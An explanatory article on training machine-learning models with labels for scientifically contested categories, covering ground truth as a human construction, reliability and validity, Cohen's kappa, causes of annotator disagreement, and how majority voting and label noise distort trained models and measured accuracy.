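# Machine learning from labels whose categories are scientifically contested

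## Labels, ground truth and contested categories

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort items from examples that people have already sorted. A spam filter learns from messages that users marked as spam, and a medical system from scans on which radiologists marked tumours. Developers have applied the same method to labels such as "major depression" and "morally wrong". A program trained on these labels will reproduce them even though specialists disagree about what the terms cover, and some doubt that each term refers to a single real thing.

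### How a model learns from labels

A label is the category that an annotator, such as a crowd worker, clinician or other expert, assigns to an item. The model is a program with many adjustable values that computes a probability for every category for each item. Training compares those probabilities with the label and adjusts the values slightly to make the label more probable, repeating this over thousands or millions of items. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the labelled category. The loss is 0.51 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Developers then measure the model's accuracy, which is the share of items held back from training for which its top category matches the label. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the labels are right, so a prediction that matches a mistaken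 label counts as correct.

Suppose five annotators read an online comment, and three call it hateful while two do not. The label distribution is 60% "hateful" and 40% "not hateful", and the majority label is "hateful". Datasets commonly keep only a hard label, meaning one category recorded as the item's answer. A hard label can come from a majority vote or from a single expert's verdict. If the data file contains only the hard label, a reader cannot distinguish this three-to-two split from a unanimous vote.

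Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, instead reserve the term for the true value behind the labels, which they note may be unknown or contested. They write that in practice teams substitute a "gold" label, often from an expert, or a "silver" label, the one given by the majority of annotators.

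### Ground truth as something people make

The phrase "ground truth" has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s, where it meant measurements taken on the ground, as opposed to readings of images from above. It still suggests bare fact. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) dispute that suggestion in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing where and when to observe, which features to record, who draws up the list of categories and who applies it. Different choices give different ground truths for the same task.

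One example is a much-used 1981 mushroom dataset with labels from an Audubon Society field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility were put in the "poisonous" class as a precaution. Users have trained on two classes ever since, and the data no longer show which mushrooms were doubtful. Labels based on instrument data also depend on how the categories are defined. A catalogue of new impact craters on Mars counted a crater as "fresh" only if one image showed the spot before the impact and another showed it after. A recent crater in a place that nobody had photographed earlier would therefore count as "not fresh", whatever it looked like. Labels from crowds rest on assumptions too. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the pictures in the image collection ImageNet, and its makers assumed that such a varied group would read the pictures alike. Even with artificial data, such as lung scans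 into which researchers have inserted fake nodules, a designer decided what a nodule looks like.

Högberg and colleagues draw from this the idea of "situated reliability", meaning that a dataset, and any model trained on it, is dependable only in a given context. They ask developers to document the choices, build more than one ground truth for the same problem, and compare a model's results on each.

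They also answer four objections, with uneven success. The first is that datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have produced other labels, which is true, but labels can depend on human choices and still be right or wrong. Merging two classes in a mushroom dataset, for example, doesn't change which mushrooms are poisonous. The second objection treats the expert as an oracle who is always correct, or as a neutral sensor. Evidence supports their reply to this one, since medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Another objection is that all this documentation is too much work. They agree that it takes work but call it necessary.

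The remaining objection is that more or better data would solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues mostly just deny this. An example in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides a fuller answer, starting with something as simple as a person's height.

### What makes a category contested

Measure someone's height *N* times with a ruler, and each reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where *h* is the true height and εₙ is the error in the *n*th reading. If the errors centre on zero, the average of the readings closes in on *h* as *N* grows. If they lean one way, it does not. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so a million profiles would average out to the wrong figure. In either case there is an *h* for the readings to miss.

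But *h* also depends on a decision about what to measure, such as whether to include hair or shoes. For someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Extra readings cannot answer these questions, but people can usually settle them by saying which length they mean. Socioeconomic status is harder because nobody can measure it directly. Researchers infer it from income, wealth, education or occupation, and their choice of measures already commits them to a view of what status is.

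A category is contested when the people who study it disagree about its existence, boundary or unity. This disagreement puts *h* in doubt, whereas ordinary labelling errors, such as those made by annotators who are tired or misread the instructions, belong in ε.

Some researchers report "emergent abilities" in language models, skills that appear abruptly once a model is large enough, while others argue that the effect is a mirage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of the ongoing disagreements over how to interpret test results. If the sceptics are right, the label "emergent" does not correctly apply to any ability.

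A dispute over where a category's boundary lies leaves most items' labels unchanged. Language models sometimes regurgitate their training data, outputting passages of it word for word or nearly so. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask whether a copied passage must be 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long to count, or 50. A whole copied page is regurgitation under either threshold, so the choice only affects passages between those lengths.

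Democracy is an example of a category whose unity is disputed. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes how some political scientists treat majority rule and minority rights as parts of one concept, while others treat them as dimensions to study separately or as the marks of different subtypes. If majority rule and minority rights are separate, two countries labeled "democratic" may have little else in common, however carefully someone assigned the label.

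Each party to such a dispute may have its own labelling definition, an explicit rule or theory for deciding which items belong in the category. An annotator can misapply a definition, but two annotators can also label the same item differently because each correctly applies a different definition. Treating one of those labels as a mistake then means taking a side in the dispute.

Jacobs and Wallach similarly distinguish disputes about how to measure a shared concept, which concern modelling assumptions, from disputes between people who understand the concept differently, which concern values. They developed this distinction for fairness, where it fits well. It fits a diagnosis less neatly, because whether depression is one illness or several is at least partly an empirical question.

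### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how consistently a labelling procedure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Annotation teams usually check reliability by having two or more people label the same items. The raw percentage of matches can mislead. Suppose two raters each say "no" to 90 items in 100 and pick their ten "yes" items at random. They will agree on about 82 of the 100 without having looked at any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen’s Kappa*, a teaching page hosted by the University of York, works from figures that give the following table for two raters and 94 items:

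| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| **Rater A: no** | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| **Total** | 67 | 27 | 94 |

The raters agree on 61 + 25 = 86 items, so the observed agreement is 86/94 = 0.915. To find the agreement that chance alone would produce, multiply each rater's totals. Chance would give 63 × 67/94 = 44.9 items on which both say yes, and 31 × 27/94 = 8.9 on which both say no. Together these make up 0.572 of the 94 items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

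κ = (0.915 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.80.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The two raters who said "no" at random would score about 0 despite agreeing 82% of the time.

Suppose a firm announces a personality type, the "solar temperament", and its manual assigns the type to everyone born on an odd-numbered day of the month. Two psychologists apply the manual to the files of 100 patients, and both identify the same 51 as solar. Observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.50, and kappa is 1. A model with access to the birth dates would soon reach 100% accuracy. The labels correctly record which patients were born on odd-numbered days but have nothing to do with temperament. Further agreement between the psychologists could not reveal this problem. Somebody would have to check whether solar patients differ from the others in any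 way that a temperament should make them differ.

Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree while all misreading a concept in the same way or sharing the same bad assumption. They interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed annotators calculated agreement and tried to increase it, partly so that outsiders would accept the data, though several acknowledged that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct. The sample, all researchers in North America, is too small and narrow to establish how common this attitude is. However, a figure they cite from earlier work suggests that checking tends to be narrow. Of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research, 56 reported whether the same annotator gave the same labels on a second occasion.

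The implications of low reliability for validity are less clear. Adcock and Collier describe two positions without choosing between them. In the first, validity concerns only errors in a consistent direction, so scattered scores may still be right on average. In the second, scores with a lot of random error cannot be valid, and reliability is necessary but never sufficient for validity. Under either position, a high kappa does not prove that a category is real, whether the category is a psychiatric diagnosis or anything else.

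### From a concept to a column of labels

Measurement theory, which social scientists developed for ideas like democracy and ideology, divides the work of turning a word into a dataset into steps. Adcock and Collier start with the background concept, which is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, use the definition to build a procedure for scoring cases, and then score the cases. Wallach and colleagues applied these steps to AI systems and added a final checking stage. Their running example is measuring how much of a language model's output demeans social groups.

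The team first has to choose the groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, say), decide what "demeaning" will mean, and tie that meaning to something visible in the text, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Disputes over existence and unity arise here, because the team assumes that the category exists when it defines it, and that several kinds of sentence belong together when it adds up their counts. Others may also contest the list of sentence types. Members of the groups might object, for example, that it leaves out sentences that call disabled people "inspirational".

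According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning teams often skip this step. The crowd workers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, received only a broad definition of a stereotype. Each worker had to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. This left the dispute unresolved, and nobody recorded which view each worker took.

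The next step is to choose a labelling procedure. Sociolinguists would be good at spotting the sentence patterns, members of the groups would bring experience of them, and crowd workers would cost the least. Whoever does the labelling needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and each counterexample sets part of the category's boundary. If the definition leaves a borderline case open, the person who writes the guidelines decides it, perhaps without noticing that people could disagree about it.

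Teams can also disagree about which items to apply the procedure to. A team that wants to know what typical users will encounter samples ordinary conversations, while one building a filter may sample conversations in which people try to provoke the model. Even with identical definitions and guidelines, the two teams could report very different amounts of demeaning text.

Checking the labels is the hardest step, because an abstract concept has no set of correct answers that everyone accepts. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the labels cover the main aspects of the concept, agree with other measures of it, differ from measures of other concepts, and predict what they should. Disagreement about what the concept means weakens some of this evidence. If two procedures use different definitions and produce different results, either a definition or a procedure may be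 at fault, and researchers cannot tell which from the results alone.

Adcock and Collier strictly separate questions of validity from disputes over definitions. Suppose a researcher objects that Mexico before 2000 should not score 5 out of 10 for democracy. On their account, the objection concerns validity if the researcher thinks the score misapplies the study's own definition, but not if the researcher thinks the definition is a poor account of democracy. Wallach and colleagues are less strict, and include the contestedness of a concept among the things a validity check should examine. The difference matters when somebody describes labels as "validated". On the stricter usage, this means the labels are valid relative to one definition, which gives a specialist who holds a rival definition no reason to accept them.

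### How often the definition is in dispute

Bean and colleagues give a rough count of how often benchmarks for language models test something whose definition is contested. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 papers that each introduced such a benchmark, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each paper, a reviewer judged whether the phenomenon under test, such as reasoning or harmlessness, has a widely agreed definition. The review's codebook lists 225 answers of "contested", 203 of "widely agreed" and 27 of "not defined".

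These figures add up to 455, ten more than the number of papers. Among papers that give a definition, the main text reports that 47.8% of definitions are contested and 52.2% agreed, but the codebook counts give 52.6% contested and 47.4% agreed. Together, the two sources support only the claim that about half are contested. "Contested" is used loosely here to cover both phenomena with many possible definitions and those with no clear definition. It does not imply doubt that the phenomena exist.

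The judgements were also labels, and they were not very reliable. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. They agreed 48.8% of the time on whether the definition was contested, with a kappa of 0.32 (in a variant that treats every answer as equally likely by chance). They agreed 53.7% of the time on the apparently simpler question of whether the paper explicitly defined its phenomenon, but kappa was only 0.07, barely above chance.

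The reviewers judged that 61.2% of the papers described the phenomenon they set out to measure as a composite of several parts and 36.5% as a single whole. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to measure the parts separately, and to state which definition they are using when several exist. Where there is no consensus, they suggest at least saying what the term excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

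## What disagreement between annotators is evidence of

Kappa measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Two pairs of annotators can each have a kappa of 0.4 when one pair is careless and the members of the other are carefully applying different definitions. Researchers need to know what caused a disagreement before they can learn anything about the category from it.

### Four causes of differing labels

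Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes. In one common task, annotators label how two neighbouring sentences relate when no word such as "because" marks the link. In one pair, taken from a novel, the narrator recalls that a man and someone called Vinca had almost nothing in common, then describes Vinca's mother, an actress. A crowd worker labelled the pair "equivalence", as if the second sentence restated the first. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, could not justify that label and thought the worker might have picked it at random.

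Annotators sometimes disagree because the item leaves out information they need. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) quotes a conversation about rail freight in which one speaker asks to hook an engine to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar. Several turns later the speakers plan to fill it with oranges, so they probably meant the boxcar. An annotator who had only the earlier lines would have to guess.

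Annotators with the same information and instructions can also hold different opinions. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three research assistants read all of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and then label its sentences with any of eight emotions. One sentence describes the old fisherman eating a raw fish to keep up his strength: "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices." One assistant chose disgust, anger and anticipation. Another chose anger and anticipation, and wrote in "determination". Both knew the story, so missing information does not explain why only one of them chose disgust.

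The remaining cause of disagreement is that annotators can use rival definitions of a label. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, as with "Historical heritage is very much the theme at Ichidani" and "Ichidani's historical heritage is important". In formal logic, the second follows only if it is true in every possible situation where the first is true. It doesn't follow in this sense, because a place can make a theme of unimportant heritage. Under a looser definition, the second follows if a typical reader would infer it, and the pair is labeled as following in the dataset. Two annotators could therefore understand both sentences perfectly and still give opposite labels. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, researchers have never formally settled which kind of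 definition to use.

In the earlier height example, a mistake is part of the error ε. When information is missing, there is still a true value *h*, but the annotator can't determine it. Rival definitions each have their own *h*, and where opinions differ there may be no single *h*. In practice, it can be hard to tell a difference of opinion from a difference of definition, because people use definitions they have never written down. The two assistants, for example, may not mean quite the same thing by "disgust".

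### Disagreement as error

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, treated all disagreement as error. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. They assumed that each patient has one true category, that each rater has fixed error rates, and that raters' errors are independent of one another given the true category. Without being given any correct answers, the model estimates from the ratings how common each category is, how often each rater errs, and how probable each category is for each patient.

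Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, worked through an example with chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers each judged whether a man had pleural thickening, a thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Let θ be the share of men who have it, αᵣ the chance that reader *r* says "yes" about a man without it, and βᵣ the chance that reader *r* says "no" about a man with it. The probability that Reader 1 says "yes" while Readers 2 and 3 say "no" is

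θ(1 − β₁)β₂β₃ + (1 − θ)α₁(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃).

The part before the plus sign covers men with thickening, and the rest covers men without it. Three readers can produce eight patterns of answers, each with a formula like this one. The EM algorithm searches for the rates that make the observed counts of all eight patterns most probable. It starts with a guess about each man, such as the majority verdict, and uses these guesses to estimate the rates. It then uses the rates to improve the estimate for each man, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

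Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening. Readers 1 and 3 missed about a quarter of the cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other men. Reader 2 missed 36% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. With these rates, the chance of thickening is 27% when only Reader 1 says "yes", but only 6% when Reader 2 is the one who does. A majority vote would record "no" in both cases.

But Reader 2 may have been no less accurate than the others. Walter and Irwig note that this reader may have used different diagnostic criteria, despite attempts to standardise them, and that Readers 1 and 3 may have made the same errors. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations. With three readers, it must estimate seven unknown rates from seven independent counts, so no counts are left to check its assumptions. A fourth reader would leave six spare counts, although a bad fit would not show which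 assumption was wrong. If two of three annotators follow one definition of a contested category, the model will treat the third annotator's different definition as a high error rate.

### Disagreement as information

In 2021 Uma and colleagues still described models of this kind as possibly the most widely adopted way to handle disagreement in crowdsourced data, but an alternative had been growing for some years. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence said that patients with severe renal failure who were given gadolinium agents showed signs of a fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". By definition, a cause is strictly sufficient for its effect, while a side effect is a condition that may arise from a drug. Yet neither experts nor lay workers could tell which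 of the two the sentence expressed, so the split vote had exposed a problem with the categories.

Aroyo and Welty found that, across 30 sentences, the overall pattern of answers from 10 workers per sentence differed from the pattern with 20, while 20 and 30 workers gave much the same result. Further experiments put the minimum for a stable pattern at about 15, so one or two annotators per sentence would not have been enough. They then scored how clearly a sentence expresses a relation by dividing the votes for that relation by the square root of the sum of the squared votes for every option. In one sentence, all 13 votes were for "symptom", which gives a score of 13/√(13²) = 1. Another received four votes for "causes", three for "associated with" and four for "other", so its score for "causes" is 4/√(16 + 9 + 16) = 0.62.

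They used the same votes to identify low-quality workers, defined as those who regularly disagreed with the crowd and agreed with no other worker. They report that such measures were more than 90% effective, but the rule would also flag a careful worker who was the only one using a rival definition.

Aroyo and Welty's experiments don't support their claim that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. Annotators' votes can show that a sentence about gadolinium is unclear, but whether gadolinium causes fibrosis doesn't depend on how anyone reads the sentence.

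In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether differing judgments were just scatter around a single answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers. Each worker rated the pair on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false given the first) to 50 (definitely true). After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

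If raters only scatter around one right answer, their ratings should roughly form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two models to all but ten of the ratings for each sentence pair, one with a single curve and one that could combine several, then checked which better predicted the remaining ten. Most pairs needed only one curve. For 20% of pairs, however, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves tended to improve the predictions. Raters split, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

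Careless errors rarely cluster in the same place twice, so a second cluster that reappears in new ratings is good evidence that carelessness didn't cause it. It is weaker evidence about what the raters disagreed on. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light and did not define which inferences should count, so some clusters may reflect different definitions. A skewed spread of ratings around one opinion could also take two bell curves to describe. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that developers should test models against the full distribution of human answers.

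The measurements in these studies are dated. They record how crowd workers answered in the 2010s, and the 20% figure comes from samples of five datasets. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the idea behind them its current name, human label variation, and defined it as plausible variation in annotation. This variation may arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or several answers are correct. The term excludes errors caused by inattention.

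Plank preferred the term "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. "Variation" suits an ambiguous sentence, which can have two good readings, but it suits some contested categories less well. If one specialist thinks depression is a single illness and another thinks it is several, they cannot both be right, even if both views are plausible.

### Five answers to one comment

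GoEmotions is a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, picks out one of the comments: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters gave these answers:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) report that three people rated each comment, and two more rated it only if the first three had no label in common. This comment had five raters, so at least one of the last two must have chosen "approval" to produce the match.

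Before training their model, Demszky and colleagues deleted every label that only one rater had chosen for a comment. For one comment, five raters had made eight choices among seven emotions, and the filter removed all but "approval", which three of the five had not chosen. In the filtered data, this comment looks the same as one that every rater called approving. The filter also left about 4,000 comments out of training because they had no shared label. Demszky and colleagues did publish all the individual ratings, so Kucharski could recover the split.

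Kucharski also compared each rater with the filtered labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and extra labels. The trained model scored 0.46, higher than 87% of the raters. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on filtered labels. A rater who notices something that nobody else mentions loses points, because the filter has deleted that label. The model's higher score therefore does not mean that it understood emotions better than the raters did.

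The five answers do not necessarily conflict. Someone can feel relief, excitement and gratitude at once, and the instructions told raters to select only the emotions they were reasonably confident about. Raters who left out "relief" were not necessarily denying it, though a form that allowed only one choice would have made it look as if they were. Raters also saw no author or forum name, so they may not have known whether the writer had been waiting for, say, a parcel or an apology, which would suggest different feelings. The "admiration" label may also be a mistake, since the guidelines defined admiration as finding something impressive or worthy of respect, which is hard to see in the comment.

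Psychologists also disagree about the emotion categories themselves. Some count six basic emotions, some find more than twenty, and others place feelings on scales such as pleasantness and arousal. The raters' votes don't reflect this dispute, because all the raters chose from the same list with the same definitions.

### Tests that separate the causes

Researchers often decide how much disagreement to treat as legitimate by asking how subjective the task is. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can be circular, since people also infer that a task is subjective from the fact that annotators disagree. Further evidence about the annotators or the items can avoid this circularity. The table shows the expected result of five tests if the disagreement has only one cause.

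| Test | Mistake | Too little information | Difference of opinion | Rival definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person labels again later | Label often changes | Label may change with a new guess | Label mostly stays | Label stays |
| Ask for reasons | Annotator cannot defend the label | Annotator fills a gap with an assumption | Annotators weigh the same facts differently | Annotators cite different rules |
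| Discussion | One annotator withdraws the label | Ends once someone supplies the fact | May continue | Moves from the item to the rule |
| Add context | Little change | Labels converge | Little change | Little change |
| Compare groups or training | Usually no pattern | Pattern if one group knows the missing fact | Pattern if the group shapes the opinion | Pattern if training taught the rule |

An annotator who has misread the instructions will repeat the same mistake every time, so a stable label can still be wrong. An unstable label can also look like a firm preference. Yung and colleagues found two workers who seemed to favour "no relation", but both had often fallen back on it when a passage was hard to interpret. Having annotators label the same passages again would help to tell a fallback from a preference, but few projects seem to do this, judging by the figures that Harvey and colleagues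 cite.

Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal errors and also disagreement that the labels don't show. Gruber and colleagues describe work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), who collected an explanation with each label and then a second round of judgments on whether the labels were valid. They also cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2023) that annotators who choose the same label may explain it differently. Two annotators can therefore agree on an item while applying different rules, and disagree only on a later one.

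When two annotators discuss a disagreement, it helps to ask each whether they would accept the other's label under the other's definition. If both say yes, they agree about the item and disagree about the definition. Agreement reached through discussion needs some caution, since a junior annotator may defer to a senior one.

Adding context has produced mixed results. According to *Emo Pillars* (2025), a paper on emotion classification, Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that more labels fit the GoEmotions comments when context is absent, as expected if missing information causes some of the variation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found the opposite for inference judgments. They swapped a word in a Wikipedia sentence for a related one, then showed raters either the two words, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34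 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs.

Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of that rise. But fitting several curves instead of one also helped more for sentences than for words, and tiredness alone should not create distinct clusters. The advantage did not grow significantly from sentences to paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people fall back on shared default meanings when they see little context, and draw on their own knowledge when they see more. If labels converge after annotators see more context, missing information probably caused the disagreement. It may have done so even if they don't converge, because the added text can introduce new ambiguities.

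Comparing groups of annotators helped explain the disagreement in one of Aroyo and Welty's cases. A sentence said that a physician was the first to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled the relation "causes" because they knew that to be true. Crowd workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. The two groups had in effect answered different questions, one about medicine and the other about the wording.

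The lack of a group pattern is less informative. The three assistants who labelled Hemingway were all women in their mid-twenties with similar academic backgrounds, yet the two who labelled most of the book chose the same main emotion only 42% of the time. It is also worth checking first that people answered at all. The third assistant gave a main emotion to 184 of 1,677 sentences and left most of the rest blank. Counting the blanks as "no emotion" gave F1 scores of about 0.08 between her and the others, but on the sentences she did label, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.40. Ohman and Koufakou attributed the blanks to limited engagement with the task rather than a different reading of the book.

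### How much of the variation is error

Yung and colleagues give one of the few direct estimates. Three crowd workers had each labelled the same 100 passages, choosing from 17 possible relations between sentences, and the researchers reviewed all 300 labels. They counted a label as agreement if it matched at least one other worker's, and assigned a cause to each of the rest.

| | Share of all labels | Share of differing labels |
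|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 35% | – |
| Inherent ambiguity | 31% | 48% |
| Cognitive demands | 15% | 23% |
| Annotation error | 11% | 17% |
| Task design | 8% | 12% |

"Error" here means a label that the researchers could not justify. This narrow test misses some mistakes, because a worker who clicks at random will sometimes choose a defensible answer, and two workers who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Some of the cases under "cognitive demands" also look like mistakes. In one, the second sentence began "After what happened", and a worker labelled the two sentences as a sequence in time, although "after" referred only to events within the second sentence. The researchers attributed 10% of all labels to complex sentences like this one. If those were also errors, the error share would be 21% of all labels and about a third of the labels that differed.

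The other causes are also hard to separate in these figures. "Inherent ambiguity" covers both passages that lacked context and passages that workers reasonably read in different ways. The task-design cases arose because workers had to choose a connecting phrase instead of naming a relation. Some avoided "in that case" where it sounded awkward, even though the relation fitted. The researchers inferred all these causes from the texts and labels, without asking the workers why they chose those labels.

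The proportions probably don't carry over to other tasks. Uma and colleagues report two collections in which annotators marked what pronouns and other phrases refer to. Ambiguity accounted for 12.6% of the disagreements in one and 31% in the other. Even so, Yung and colleagues' results are evidence against both treating all variation as noise and preserving every label as somebody's perspective. In their experiments, a model of individual annotators did much worse with 17 relations than with five, and they attribute this partly to inconsistent answers in difficult cases.

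### Disagreement, agreement and contested categories

Annotators can disagree heavily about a category that nobody contests. The speakers in the rail-freight conversation left unclear what "it" referred to, but that is no reason to doubt the categories "engine" and "boxcar". In a set of street photographs that Uma and colleagues discuss, the official label for one picture was "street", while every annotator chose "inside city". Both labels can fit the same picture.

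Kappa can also be low because a category is rare. If two raters each catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, with independent errors, kappa is 0.72 when half the patients have the condition and 0.23 when 2% have it. Walter and Irwig gave this dependence on prevalence as a reason to estimate error rates directly where possible.

Agreement may only show that annotators share a manual, as the two psychologists did with the solar temperament. Aroyo and Welty cite guidelines from 2002 for marking relations such as where a person is located. One example is a sentence about Monica Lewinsky, who "came here to get away from the chaos in" Washington. Under the guidelines, geographic relations don't change, so the correct label was that she is located in Washington. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with each other, but many ordinary readers would say they are wrong.

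In Aroyo and Welty's experience, more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality. But Uma and colleagues describe a 2014 study of part-of-speech labeling in which increasingly detailed guidelines failed to settle cases such as "stone" in "stone lion", which can be read as a noun or an adjective. Some disputes therefore persist under detailed guidelines, but a project cannot assume they will.

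GoEmotions has the same limitation. Demszky and colleagues found that agreement tended to be highest for emotions with obvious verbal cues, such as "thanks" for gratitude, and lowest for grief and nervousness. This reflects how openly people express a feeling in a comment, and does not make gratitude a sounder category than grief. A statistical analysis also found that raters who had the list and its definitions in front of them could reliably tell all 27 emotions apart. This cannot establish that emotions come in 27 kinds instead of six, since no rater worked from a list of six.

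## How doubt about a category passes into a trained model

A classifier learns how likely each label is for a given input, without access to the condition or quality the label is supposed to name. That likelihood depends partly on who did the labelling, how reliably they worked and which definition they used. Fairly simple mathematics shows how each of these affects the trained model.

### What cross-entropy loss teaches a model

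Take a group of patients whose records look identical to a model, and call those records *x*. Let *q* be the share of these patients whom clinicians have labelled "depressed". If the model gives each of them a probability *p* of having the label, its average cross-entropy loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the loss is lowest. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches P(y | x), the probability of the label *y* given the input *x*.

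Depression itself appears nowhere in this derivation. To bring it in, let η be the share of these patients who really are depressed, *a* the chance that a clinician misses a depressed patient, and *b* the chance that a clinician wrongly labels someone else. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the relation between them, which in this notation is

q = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η).

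If 70% of the patients are depressed, and clinicians miss 20% of them (*a*) and wrongly label 10% of the others as depressed (*b*), then the share labelled depressed is q = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59, and the model learns 59%. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true share, η = (q − b)/(1 − a − b) = 0.49/0.7 = 0.7. But the model would also learn 59% if clinicians never erred and 59% of the patients were depressed, and more labels from the same clinicians would not help distinguish these cases. The problem is worse for a contested category, because specialists don't agree on who counts as depressed and so have no agreed η against which to measure *a* and *b*.

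### What a majority vote does to the target

Three of five annotators called the comment in the earlier example hateful. If developers train on all five votes, the loss for this comment is −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's predicted probability that the comment is hateful. This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. If they keep only the majority label, the loss is −ln *p*, which keeps falling until *p* reaches 1, so the model is trained toward 100% even though the annotators split 60/40.

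In practice a model cannot fit every comment separately. It gives similar comments similar probabilities, and the majority votes on those comments will not all go the same way. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling any comment of this type hateful. The probability that at least three out of five do so is

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.68,

so a model trained on the majority labels will learn 68%. With panels of 25 annotators it would learn 85%, and with panels of 101 about 98%. The annotators are just as divided as before, but the model has become almost certain.

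Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Training on every label recovers the annotators' own probabilities, while training on majority labels produces a model that is too confident, and more so with more annotators per item. Their experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one agreed with the theory. Majority voting has an advantage when a developer's assumptions about how annotators make errors are wrong. In that case, a model trained on majority labels still gets better at separating the classes when each item has more annotators, while a model trained on all the labels gains little.

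The theory assumes that all annotators define the categories the same way and differ only in how reliably they apply the definitions. It therefore covers careless annotators but not those who hold rival definitions.

### Measured accuracy when labels are unreliable

Unreliable labels also distort the test of a finished model, because developers usually take the test labels from the same source as the training labels. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, give a formula for the effect on models that sort people into patients and healthy controls:

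acc = κ·acc₀ + (1 − κ)/2.

Here acc₀ is the accuracy the model would have against correct diagnoses, acc is its accuracy against the recorded ones, and κ is the kappa of the diagnoses. If κ is 0.28, a model that diagnoses 90% of people correctly will appear to be correct for 0.28 × 0.90 + 0.36 ≈ 61% of them.

Let *e* be the share of wrong labels. With two classes, the model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so acc = acc₀(1 − e) + (1 − acc₀)e. Schnack and Kahn get their formula by setting *e* to (1 − κ)/2.

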